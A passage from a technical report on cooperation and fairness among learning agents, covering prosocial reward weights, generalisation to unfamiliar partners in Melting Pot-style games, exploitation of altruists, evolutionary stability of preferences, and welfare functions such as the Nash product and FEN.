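| Own choice, partner's choice | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
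| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Best reply** | Cooperate if p is above 1/2 | Cooperate if p is below 1/2 | Always defect |

In the Stag Hunt, the selfish partners had learned to defect, so responders trained against them always defected too. Responders trained against varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They occasionally cooperated with a constant defector, which Madhushani and colleagues describe as harmless. But under their payoffs, cooperating with a defector earns 0 instead of 2, which may be one reason the overall lead was so small.

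In Chicken, responders trained against varied partners learned the opposite rule, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors. This earned them more from partners that always cooperated, but most test partners defected often. With test partners that cooperated about 40% of the time, responders trained against selfish partners cooperated more and earned more. Cooperating is the better reply to a partner with a fixed 40% chance of cooperating, since it earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2. The varied partners had mostly been strong cooperators or strong defectors, so the responders trained against them probably had little practice with partners in between.

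In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating against any partner that ignores what the responder does. The varied partners all ignored it, and their training rewards explain why. For an agent at 60°, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4.1 and defecting is worth 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting is worth 1.4. Cooperating is worth more in both cases, so the agent has no reason to make its choice depend on its partner. A selfish agent has no reason to either.

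A wider range of angles would not have solved the problem, because no angle makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game, if one treats each meeting separately. Agents above about 34° always do better by cooperating, and agents below about 14° always do better by defecting. Agents between the two do best by defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors.

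Many of the test partners did return cooperation. If a partner cooperates until the responder first defects, the responder earns 3n by cooperating throughout n meetings and 5 + (n − 1) by defecting throughout. Cooperating therefore earns more when there are at least three meetings, but a responder that has never met a partner that retaliates has had no chance to learn this.

### Larger populations

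In the experiment on population size from the previous section, McKee and colleagues varied an agent's partners without changing anyone's preferences. Agents in the same population differed because they had different random starting points and separate experience. An agent in a population of one trained only with copies of itself. After training, the experimenters mixed agents from different populations, for instance placing one agent from one population with five from another in HarvestPatch.

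Three other games had different kinds of incentives. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In Overcooked, two players share a reward for every soup they deliver. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete, so the study used Elo ratings, which measure skill from match results.

| Game | Chance that two of eight agents act differently | Score, population of one | Score, population of eight |
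|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 192 | 184 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
| Capture the Flag | 0.44 | Elo 751 | Elo 1,123 |

The rating gap in Capture the Flag corresponds to winning about 89% of matches. Much of the gain in Overcooked came from adding a second agent, which raised the score to 263.6. The changes in Traffic Navigation and HarvestPatch were well within the variation between runs.

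The benefit plausibly depends on whether a partner's habits change what an agent should do. To make a soup, someone has to put three tomatoes in a pot, wait, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. A cook that has only worked with copies of itself can rely on its partner for certain steps, and then gets stuck when a stranger does different ones. In HarvestPatch, the agents differed from each other about as much as in Capture the Flag, but eating apples quickly may have been a good short-term response to all of them. McKee and colleagues did not test this explanation. In Traffic Navigation, the populations varied so little that the result provides almost no evidence about the effect of variety.

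All these strangers had learned the same game with the same algorithm, which makes the test easier than Melting Pot's. Unfamiliar maps were a much bigger obstacle than unfamiliar partners. Single agents trained on one Overcooked kitchen earned 0.4 on average in new kitchens, while those trained on 10,000 earned 274. In HarvestPatch, varied maps seemed to help an agent's companions more than the agent itself. Agents earned the most when they had trained on one map and joined a group trained on many, and the least when the reverse was true.

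### Preferences that change every episode

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) drew new preferences for every agent in every training episode and left the agents partly uncertain about those preferences, which produced partners that react. Baker argues that agents trained to be purely prosocial never see anyone defect, so they are unprepared for a world with uncooperative people and machines.

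At the start of an episode, the program randomly divides the agents into groups, some of which may contain only one agent. Each agent gets random weights on its own reward and on the rewards of the others in its group. It then sees a noisy version of everyone's weights and is told how noisy that version is. The noise differs between agents, so one agent may know that it shares rewards with another while the other can only guess. In testing, all agents are selfish, and each knows that the others are too.

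In Baker's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. An agent does better by cooperating in a single round if its weight on the other player's reward exceeds 1/3. The two players share rewards in half of all episodes, and the random weight exceeds 1/3 in three quarters of those. Each agent therefore has an immediate reason to cooperate in 37.5% of episodes, but its partner often cannot tell which ones.

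This uncertainty gives agents a reason to watch each other. If an agent's partner cooperates, the two probably share rewards, so cooperating in return is likely to increase the agent's own reward. If the partner defects, they probably don't share rewards. Once agents have learned to reciprocate, even a selfish agent can gain by cooperating with them.

Baker trained each version ten times, with a 10% chance that the game would end after each round. Selfish learners learned to always defect. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other in the ten-round test, even though none of them had any concern for the other player by then. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The agents had not trained with either program, so this was a zero-shot test, but with very simple partners.

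Further experiments show how much the differences in information matter:

- When both agents received the same noisy information, they learned to defect.
- When they had equally reliable information but saw different noisy values, they cooperated with each other, but often kept cooperating with a constant defector as well.
- When groups shared rewards equally and everyone knew who belonged to which group, the agents never learned reciprocity.

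Baker also had agents play against older versions of one another 10% of the time, which made reciprocity much more stable.

In a three-player version, two random players met in each round while the third watched. To test whether agents had learned to track reputations, Baker had one agent only watch until the last round, then paired it with a program it had observed. The agent usually defected if the program had defected against others, and cooperated if it had cooperated with them. Selfish agents and agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this.

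Reciprocity did not always benefit everyone. In a survival game called Oasis, three agents competed for food that could support only two. Agents trained with uncertain preferences survived longer on average than selfish ones, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food.

Baker's agents also reached high collective returns in Harvest and Cleanup, where random preferences were enough and uncertainty made no difference. Baker reports only the groups' returns for these two games, so it is unclear whether the agents would have done well with partners they had not trained with.

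### Varied strategies among selfish agents

Partners can also differ in strategy rather than preferences. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents that could remember every earlier round of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Half the time, an agent played another learner. Otherwise it played a simple program with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent did not know which kind of partner it had.

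Such programs can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose a program cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(a − b), so the agent gains overall if a − b is above 1/2. If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this holds for one program in eight. An agent therefore has to find out which programs respond strongly enough.

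The learners came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms and across ten seeds. When Weis and colleagues removed the random programs, the learners defected. They also defected when they knew from the start who their partner was, so cooperation depended on having to work out a partner's strategy.

Separate experiments suggest how this leads to cooperation. An agent trained only against the programs learned to adjust to its partner during a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this by steering it into cooperation while keeping the larger share of the rewards. When two agents with this skill trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, though with one of the two algorithms some pairs later fell back into defection.

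### What the Melting Pot contest measured

A contest in 2023 tested a much wider range of methods with unfamiliar partners. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 unseen scenarios in four games, including Clean Up and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In some scenarios, a team's agents were the majority and had to deal with a few newcomers, while in others they were the newcomers in an established group. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winners wrote separate rules by hand for each game instead of training their agents.

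Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out which social skills the entries had. The organisers had tagged each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Tešić and colleagues kept seven tags that went with lower scores:

- coping with prosocial newcomers
- fitting in as a visitor
- acting under time pressure
- following conventions
- teaching
- forgiveness
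- reciprocity

Their statistical model gives each entry an ability between 0 and 1 for each tag, plus a base rate. It predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each tag, using the ability if the scenario has the tag and the base rate if it does not. Dividing an ability by the base rate therefore shows how much a tag changes the predicted score.

The winning team's best entry had a base rate of 0.837. Its ability as a visitor was 0.974, so its predicted score was 16% higher in scenarios with that tag. Its ability for reciprocity was only 0.416, so a need for reciprocity halved its predicted score. Several lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. High scorers differed from the rest mainly in their higher base rates, and small differences in base rate have a large effect on predicted scores. In a scenario without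 any of the tags, the model raises the base rate to the seventh power, which gives about 0.29 for a base rate of 0.837 but only 0.15 for 0.76.

These abilities are inferred from returns in tagged scenarios, not from observed behaviour. An entry could score highly for reciprocity without ever reciprocating if it earned a lot in scenarios where the organisers thought reciprocity was necessary. The tags for teaching and for punishing defectors applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the data cannot separate the two abilities. The model also ignores which game a scenario belongs to. The winning entry did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its low score for reciprocity may partly reflect a general weakness in that game. The tags predicted scores poorly for several entries.

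*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents a later contest that extends this kind of test to agents built on language models.

The 2023 contest ranked teams only by what their own agents earned. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high returns often left the test partners with low ones. In a game about claiming territory, two agents from one team eliminated the only outsider and then divided the land between them. Trivedi and colleagues recommend that future contests also measure how the test partners fare. Madhushani and colleagues' scores have the same limitation because they count only the responder's return. In Chicken, a responder that learns to defect against a constant cooperator raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers its partner's from 3 to 2, and this counts as better generalisation on the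 test.

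## When selfish agents exploit prosocial ones

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent whose weight on others exceeds 1/4 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner defects and earns 4, while the prosocial agent earns 0. Two selfish agents would have earned 1 each, so the pair's total is twice as high, but the prosocial agent is worse off by 1 and its partner is better off by 3.

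More training will not stop the exploited agent from cooperating, because cooperating still gives it a higher training reward than defecting would.

A claim that prosocial training "works" can therefore mean that the group gains, that the prosocial agent gains, or that the agent's owner would choose to make it prosocial. In this example the group gains but the agent loses, so the owner's choice depends on who owns the partner.

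When an agent can choose how much to give, the weight w it puts on its partner's reward also determines how much it loses. Suppose the agent gives up an amount g, and a selfish partner receives 4√g and gives nothing back. The agent keeps giving until its weighted loss from giving more would exceed the partner's weighted gain, which happens at g = 4(w/(1 − w))².

| Weight on others, w | Agent gives up | Partner receives | Group gains |
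|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Raising the weight w from 1/3 to 0.5 adds 1 to the group's gain and 3 to the agent's loss. Above 0.5, the agent loses more and the group gains less. When the first units given do the most good, a moderate weight brings the group most of the benefit with only a small part of the loss to the agent.

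### Random meetings and selection

Suppose a fraction x of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random. A cooperator gets 3 whenever its partner cooperates, so it earns 3x on average. A defector gets the same amount from cooperating partners and always takes an extra 1, so it earns 3x + 1. Cooperators therefore earn 1 less than defectors, whether they are rare or common. The population's average payoff is 1 + 2x, which rises with the fraction of cooperators.

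Selection depends on how much each type earns relative to the other, so high average earnings don't protect the cooperators. If each type reproduces in proportion to its earnings, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has fewer than 1% after 11 generations, and average earnings fall from 2.8 to about 1. Software agents face similar pressure if owners keep copying whichever agents earn the most.

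Selection depends only on behaviour. An agent at w = 0.2 defects in this game just as a selfish agent does, so selection does not remove it.

### Hidden and visible preferences

Economists have studied which preferences survive when agents act on their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs, the payoffs set by the game itself. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) build on a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) for large populations whose members meet in random pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. In a finite symmetric game, such a population is stable only if it plays a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs. Any symmetric equilibrium is stable if a player who deviates from it alone always gets a lower material payoff. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma and meets this condition, so it is the stable outcome.

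The result can change if agents can see each other's preferences. This does not help an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish partner defects anyway. But it helps the equality-seekers described earlier, who prefer to match their partner's move. Two equality-seekers who recognise each other can both cooperate and earn 3. Against a selfish partner they defect and earn 1, and selfish agents also earn 1 against each other. Even a few equality-seekers therefore do better than a selfish majority, provided that pairs of them settle on cooperation rather than mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

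Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilise an equilibrium if it fully reveals the partner's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that every strict equilibrium is stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it. In the running game, an equality-seeker cooperates only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will, and an almost uninformative signal cannot make it that sure while equality-seekers are rare.

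An agent that simply gives weight to its partner's reward can also profit if the partner knows this and acts differently as a result. Suppose two agents choose efforts x and y on a joint project, and the first earns x(1 + y) − x². Each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. If both are selfish, each chooses an effort of 1. The table shows what happens if the first agent instead has a weight of w = 0.375, and so values its partner's payoff at 0.6 times its own.

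| First agent | Efforts | First agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prosocial, and the partner knows | 1.5 and 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |
| Prosocial, but the partner thinks it is selfish | 1.3 and 1 | 0.91 | 1.3 |

A selfish partner works harder when it expects more effort from a prosocial agent, and the prosocial agent gains more from this than it loses through its own extra effort. The partner gains even more, but in a large population the preference still spreads, because a rare prosocial agent earns 1.125 while nearly all selfish agents meet one another and earn 1.

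Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that in almost every game some departure from maximising one's own payoff is an advantage. The departure need not be altruistic. In a game where one agent's hard work leads the other to slack off, a known altruist would do worse than a selfish agent.

### Meeting one's own kind

Prosocial preferences can survive even when other agents cannot observe them, if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that an agent of one type meets its own type minus the probability that an agent of the other type meets that first type. σ is 0 under random matching and 1 if agents meet only their own type.

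With a constant σ, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − σ)x. The difference between their earnings is

3[σ + (1 − σ)x] − [1 + 3(1 − σ)x] = 3σ − 1.

Cooperators therefore do better whenever σ is above 1/3, again regardless of their share of the population. Siblings who each copy the type of a randomly chosen parent have σ = 1/2, because half the time they copy the same parent. Shared neighbourhoods, schools and religions can also bring similar people together. Among software agents, σ would be high if most of them interacted with copies of themselves.

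Alger and Weibull's main result concerns preferences rather than fixed moves. They define a type called *homo moralis*, which maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same.

The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (choosing what would be best if both players chose it). The type with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it resists invasion by rare mutants that would behave differently. Types that usually behave differently from the stable type are open to invasion. The proof assumes symmetric two-player games, private preferences, and players who know how common each type is and respond optimally. It also assumes that the stable type has a single best reply to each strategy. The result that other types are open to invasion also requires a wide enough range of possible mutants.

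In the running game, *homo moralis* cooperates when κ is above 1/3. An ordinary weight on others has the same effect when w/(1 − w) is above 1/3, or equivalently when w is above the usual threshold of 1/4. The two preferences can differ in other games. In the earlier Stag Hunt with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and −2, an agent with κ above 3/4 hunts even when its partner is certain to forage, but no agent with w below 1 does so. The result therefore supports a kind of moral reasoning that only sometimes coincides with SVO.

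### How altruism can make equilibria worse

Prosocial agents can also lose when no one exploits them. Suppose two drivers each have their own direct road, where a trip takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on the road. Each driver can instead take the other's direct road and then a 15-minute detour that no one else uses.

| First driver's route, second driver's route | First trip | Second trip | Total |
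|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, direct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Direct, detour | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Detour, direct | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Detour, detour | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A selfish driver always prefers the direct road, so two selfish drivers end up with the best total travel time. But if two drivers at w = 0.5 both start on the detour, neither will switch alone, because switching would shorten the driver's own trip by 5 minutes and lengthen the other's by 10. Any weight above 1/3 keeps them there, although both taking their direct roads is also an equilibrium. If one driver were selfish, it would switch to its direct road, and the altruist could then cut its own trip from 35 minutes to 10 by switching too.

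This is an example of a congestion game, in which a resource becomes more costly as more players use it. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied the price of anarchy in such games when costs rise linearly with use. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate the result for players who count each other player's cost at α times their own. The worst equilibrium can cost up to

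(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times the optimum. This limit is 2.5 for selfish players and rises to 3 when everyone minimises the group's total cost.

Chen and colleagues explain that one player's move can affect many others. An altruist may therefore stay put where a selfish player would leave, which makes more outcomes stable, both good and bad. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) shows that as α rises from 0 to 1, the upper bound on the cost of the *best* equilibrium falls from about 1.58 times the optimum to exactly the optimum. A designer who can choose where the agents start may therefore still prefer altruists.

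These limits describe the worst possible games, and altruism does not always raise them. If every player picks just one resource from the same list, the limit for uniformly altruistic players falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises. When some drivers on a road network are fully selfish and the rest are fully altruistic, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* finds that the possible harm is greater if travel times rise more steeply with traffic, and that it disappears as the altruists' share approaches zero or one.

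### Network neighbours in Harvest and Cleanup

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed prosocial and selfish learners in the same group. Each agent trained on its own reward plus the full rewards of certain neighbours in a network. The network determined whose rewards an agent valued but did not affect the game itself. Most groups had five agents, and Gao and Ventresca trained each combination of network and preference with five random seeds.

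In one network, three of the five agents formed a triangle. When agents valued only the members of their own triangle, these three shared a team reward and the other two were selfish. The selfish agents collected more apples than the triangle's members in both Harvest and Cleanup.

In Cleanup, two members of the triangle cleaned almost full-time. Cleaning made up 99.9% of their total cleaning actions and apples eaten, compared with 0.7% for the third member, who mostly ate. The two outsiders also ate and never cleaned. The cleaners were little worse off than members of an entirely selfish group, who averaged only about 3 points each. They mainly lost a share of the harvest that their work made possible.

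In Harvest, one member of the triangle used the fining beam about four times as often as the other members, and about as often as the outsiders. A fine reduces its target's reward far more than its user's, so a prosocial agent can fine outsiders to protect its partners' apples at little loss to itself. Gao and Ventresca interpret the behaviour this way, but the outsiders still earned more.

It is less clear whether the group as a whole gained in Harvest. The 95% interval for the group's total was 62 to 68 when agents valued only their triangle, and 104 to 120 when they valued all their direct neighbours. But selfish agents averaged 48 each, which would come to about 242 for five. Unless these figures are on different scales, both preferences made the group worse off.

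The star network, in which four outer agents are linked only to a hub, shows that outcomes depend heavily on who cares about whom. Gao and Ventresca report a network index that can be used to calculate the hub's share of the group's reward.

| Whose rewards agents value | Hub's share, Harvest | Hub's share, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 20% | 25% |
| The hub values all four others, and they value the hub | 3% | 0% |
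| The outer agents value the hub, and the hub is selfish | 38% | 66% |

In the second arrangement, every agent was prosocial towards at least one other, but the hub ended up with almost nothing. It had the most reason to clean because it valued four other agents, while each of them valued only one. An agent can therefore lose to partners that are also prosocial, but less so.

### Mixed moral types and the choice of partner

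In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi let agents choose whom to play with, which might protect prosocial agents by letting them avoid known defectors. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report, with the same payoffs. In each of 30,000 episodes, each of 16 agents saw everyone's last move, picked a partner and played one round.

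Besides selfish agents, there were four prosocial types:

- Utilitarians trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, which is equivalent to w = 0.5.
- Kind agents received a reward of 5 for cooperating, whatever happened.
- Norm-followers received a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated on its last move.
- Equality agents trained on how equal the two payoffs were.

Each prosocial type had an antisocial opposite, such as an aggressive type rewarded for defecting. The experimenters trained nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other types, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

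Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were utilitarian or kind. Much of this came from the agents' types, since a population with eight utilitarians, one kind agent and one norm-follower had ten agents out of 16 (63%) with a direct reason to cooperate. The selfish agent in such a population mostly learned to defect, and cooperated only 10% of the time by the second half of training. The selfish agent cooperated most among equality agents, at nearly 40%, and they cooperated about as often.

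Prosocial types generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones, and norm-followers earned the least. Norm-followers cooperated almost all the time but tended to pick antisocial partners, which then defected against them. A norm-follower risks a penalty in its training reward only when its partner has just cooperated, so a known defector is the safest partner. Being exploited does not lower its training reward, because that reward does not include the game's payoffs.

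In populations where most agents were norm-followers, some antisocial agents earned especially high returns. Partner choice therefore let exploiters keep finding agents to exploit, because the norm specified how to treat cooperators but gave agents no reason to prefer cooperators as partners.

### What an owner would choose

An owner who has one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cares only about that agent's return would make it selfish. An owner of both agents would want them to cooperate, and would prefer even one exploiting the other, for a total return of 4, to both defecting, for a total of 2.

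Between these extremes, suppose one owner controls a fraction f of the agents in a large population, agents meet at random, and everyone else's agents defect. If the owner makes all its agents cooperate, each gives up 1 per meeting and its partner gains 3. The partner also belongs to the owner with probability f, so cooperation raises the owner's total when 3f > 1, which requires more than a third of the population. With 40%, its agents average 1.2 per meeting instead of 1, while everyone else's average 2.2. An owner that competes with the others for customers or investment might still refuse to cooperate, because its rivals gain more than it does.

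An owner whose agents can recognise each other does better by having them cooperate among themselves and defect against outsiders. Its agents then earn 1.8 each, while outsiders earn 1. This protects the owner's agents, but outsiders lose the benefit of their cooperation.

In the joint project, by contrast, the owner of a single agent would make it prosocial if the partner could verify the preference. The owner would do the same in a Stag Hunt if one reliable hunter is enough to get its partner to hunt stag too. The owner's choice therefore depends on how partners respond, and a rise in the group's total is not enough to determine it.

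### Cooperating conditionally

The usual response to exploitation is to make cooperation depend on what the partner does. Over ten rounds of the running game against a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator earns 0. Tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round and earns 9, while an agent that always defects earns 10. However, tit-for-tat protects itself by withdrawing most of the benefit to its partner, which reduces the pair's total from 40 to 22. Against another conditional cooperator, it loses nothing and both earn 30.

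Baker's experiments with uncertain preferences showed that agents can learn such reciprocity, but it requires repeated meetings or information about a partner's past. Chiva Gil's *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies reputations that third parties assign in large populations in which the same two agents seldom meet again.

An orientation can be conditional. Cheng's *Emergence of Cooperative Societies in Evolutionary Games Using a Social Orientation Model* treats the SVO angle as a target for the ratio between two players' accumulated payoffs. Each round, an agent picks the move it expects to bring the ratio closer to its target. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4, an agent at 45° behaves exactly like tit-for-tat.

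An agent at about 56° is content with 40% of the combined payoff. Against a constant defector, it cooperates occasionally and averages 0.91 per round, while the defector averages 1.36. It therefore loses only 0.09 per round compared with mutual defection, whereas an unconditional cooperator loses 1.

Cheng also simulated the evolution of such agents, starting from ten random angles between 0° and 90° and occasionally adding mutants. In one run, prosocial agents took over quickly, but selfish ones gradually replaced them and dominated after about 4,000 generations. Prosocial agents suddenly regained the majority around generation 10,000. Such cycles plausibly occur because very generous agents lose little while defectors are rare, and can then become common enough for the next selfish mutants to exploit.

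## Collective objectives that count fairness

A team reward that sums the agents' returns gives an apple the same value whoever eats it. If two agents can end up with returns of 10 and 0 or with 4 each, the unequal outcome earns the higher team reward, 10 rather than 8. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery company whose learning agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for those locations, the agent neglects others instead.

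Sometimes no set of weights makes an equal division score highest. Suppose the possible returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the two agents' weights add up to 1. One agent then has a weight of at least 1/2, so giving that agent 10 and the other 0 scores at least 5, while the equal division scores 4. To get the equal division, a designer needs a welfare function other than a weighted sum of returns.

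### Three alternatives to the sum

The simplest alternative is the minimum, which counts only the worst-off agent's return. The Nash product multiplies all the returns together. The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank outcomes in the same way. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds up the results. Unlike the equality score, it also rises when everyone earns more. The table uses Gini weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

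| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25, 5, 2 | 32 | 2 | 250 | 6.8 |
| 12, 12, 9 | 33 | 9 | 1,296 | 10.5 |
| 70, 0, 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |

All three alternatives rank the first outcome above the second, whereas the sum does the opposite. The minimum differs from the others on the third outcome because it does not count two agents' gains of 2 each if the third agent loses 1. The Gini function gives its highest score to the last row, where one agent takes everything, because its weights are fixed and a large enough gain for the richest agent can outweigh any loss to the others. The Nash product is zero whenever any agent's return is zero, however much the others gain.

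Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair welfare function to meet three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** welfare rises if someone gains and nobody loses.
- **Impartiality:** swapping the returns of two agents makes no difference.
- **Equity:** welfare rises when reward moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

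The sum meets efficiency and impartiality but not equity, since a transfer between agents leaves it unchanged. The minimum is impartial but fails efficiency, because it is the same for (10, 10, 10) and (10, 20, 20). Transfers between agents who are both above the bottom also leave it unchanged. The equality score fails efficiency too, because it doesn't depend on how much everyone earns. The Gini function meets all three conditions if its weights are positive and strictly decreasing, and the Nash product meets them if all returns are positive.

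### Comparing returns between agents

These functions can rank outcomes misleadingly if the agents' rewards are on different scales. If the first agent's rewards are ten times larger, the first two outcomes in the table become (100, 10, 10) and (250, 5, 2), and the Gini function scores the second higher, at 44.3 to 25. If the first agent's rewards are ten times smaller, the outcomes become (1, 10, 10) and (2.5, 5, 2), and the minimum is higher for the second, at 2 to 1. The Nash product is four times as large for the first outcome in every case, because rescaling one agent's returns multiplies both products by the same number.

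Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this property to argue for the Nash product. Their four axioms are efficiency, impartiality, a continuity condition, and a requirement that a comparison of two policies depend only on the ratio between each agent's returns under them. They prove that only the Nash product, or a function that ranks policies identically, satisfies all four. But the fourth axiom rules out comparing the sizes of different agents' returns, so someone who thinks such comparisons make sense has little reason to accept it.

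The Nash product also depends on where each agent's scale starts. If the third agent receives an extra 100 whatever happens, the original outcomes become (10, 10, 110) and (25, 5, 102), and the second now has the larger product, 12,750 compared with 11,000. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as getting nothing. Negative returns are also a problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number.

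Comparing agents' returns is straightforward in Cleanup or Harvest, where every agent gets a reward of 1 per apple. The comparison is harder to justify when rewards represent the interests of different people or when separate designers have chosen them.

### Fairness in each episode or on average

Suppose two agents take turns winning everything, with returns of (10, 0) in one episode and (0, 10) in the next. Their average returns are (5, 5), but every episode is as unequal as possible. The table compares this with an arrangement that gives each agent 4 in every episode.

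| | Minimum of the average returns | Average of the minimum in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 5 | 0 |
| 4 each in every episode | 4 | 4 |

Fan and colleagues maximise average welfare per episode, because otherwise a policy could count as fair even when every episode it produces is unfair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for maximising the welfare of average returns instead, on the grounds that the per-episode version cannot guarantee fairness. But for the minimum, the Gini function and the geometric mean, average welfare per episode is never higher than the welfare of average returns, so a policy that scores well on the first must score at least as well on the second. The paper's own method also maximises average welfare per episode, since it rewards each action for how much it adds to the welfare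 of the rewards collected so far, and over an episode these additions sum to the welfare of the final returns.

Whether to measure fairness within each episode or across several depends on what an episode represents. Taking turns by the day seems fair if an episode is one day's use of a shared machine. But if an episode is a season in which every agent has to eat, a good average over several seasons doesn't help an agent that starved in the first.

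### FEN

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented an early learning method for fairness, called FEN. It gives each agent a reward that depends on the group's average and on how far the agent is from it:

fair-efficient reward = (ū / c) / (0.1 + |u / ū − 1|).

Here u is the agent's average reward per step so far, ū is the mean of u over all agents, and c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step. In their job-scheduling task, four agents share one resource, and whoever occupies it earns 1 per step. If one agent occupies it permanently, ū is 0.25. That agent's fair-efficient reward is 0.25/3.1, or about 0.08, and the others each get about 0.23. If all four use it equally, each gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

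The formula penalises an agent for being above average as much as for being below it, which can conflict with efficiency. Suppose ten agents all earn 1 and one of them could earn 1.1 without reducing what the others earn. Taking the extra 0.1 would cut its fair-efficient reward from 10 to about 5.3, so the agent does better by leaving it. Jiang and Lu prove that optimal FEN policies are efficient, but they assume that agents can divide the resources in any proportion, whereas here only one agent can take the extra 0.1.

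A single policy struggled to learn from this reward, so Jiang and Lu gave each agent a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward, and the others learn varied behaviours that leave resources to other agents. The controller mostly picks the selfish sub-policy when the agent is below average. Without this hierarchy, resource use in job scheduling fell from 90% to 57%.

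In a second task, ten Pac-Man characters hunt ghosts and grow larger and faster with each one they eat, so early winners tend to keep winning. The next table gives averages over five runs. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of returns divided by their mean, so it is 0 when all returns are equal.

| Agents train on | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent's share of time | Ghosts eaten | Coefficient of variation | Ghosts eaten by worst-off agent |
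|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0% | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 5% | 527 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Minimum | 47% | 0.30 | 7% | 18 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 4% | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 18% | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |

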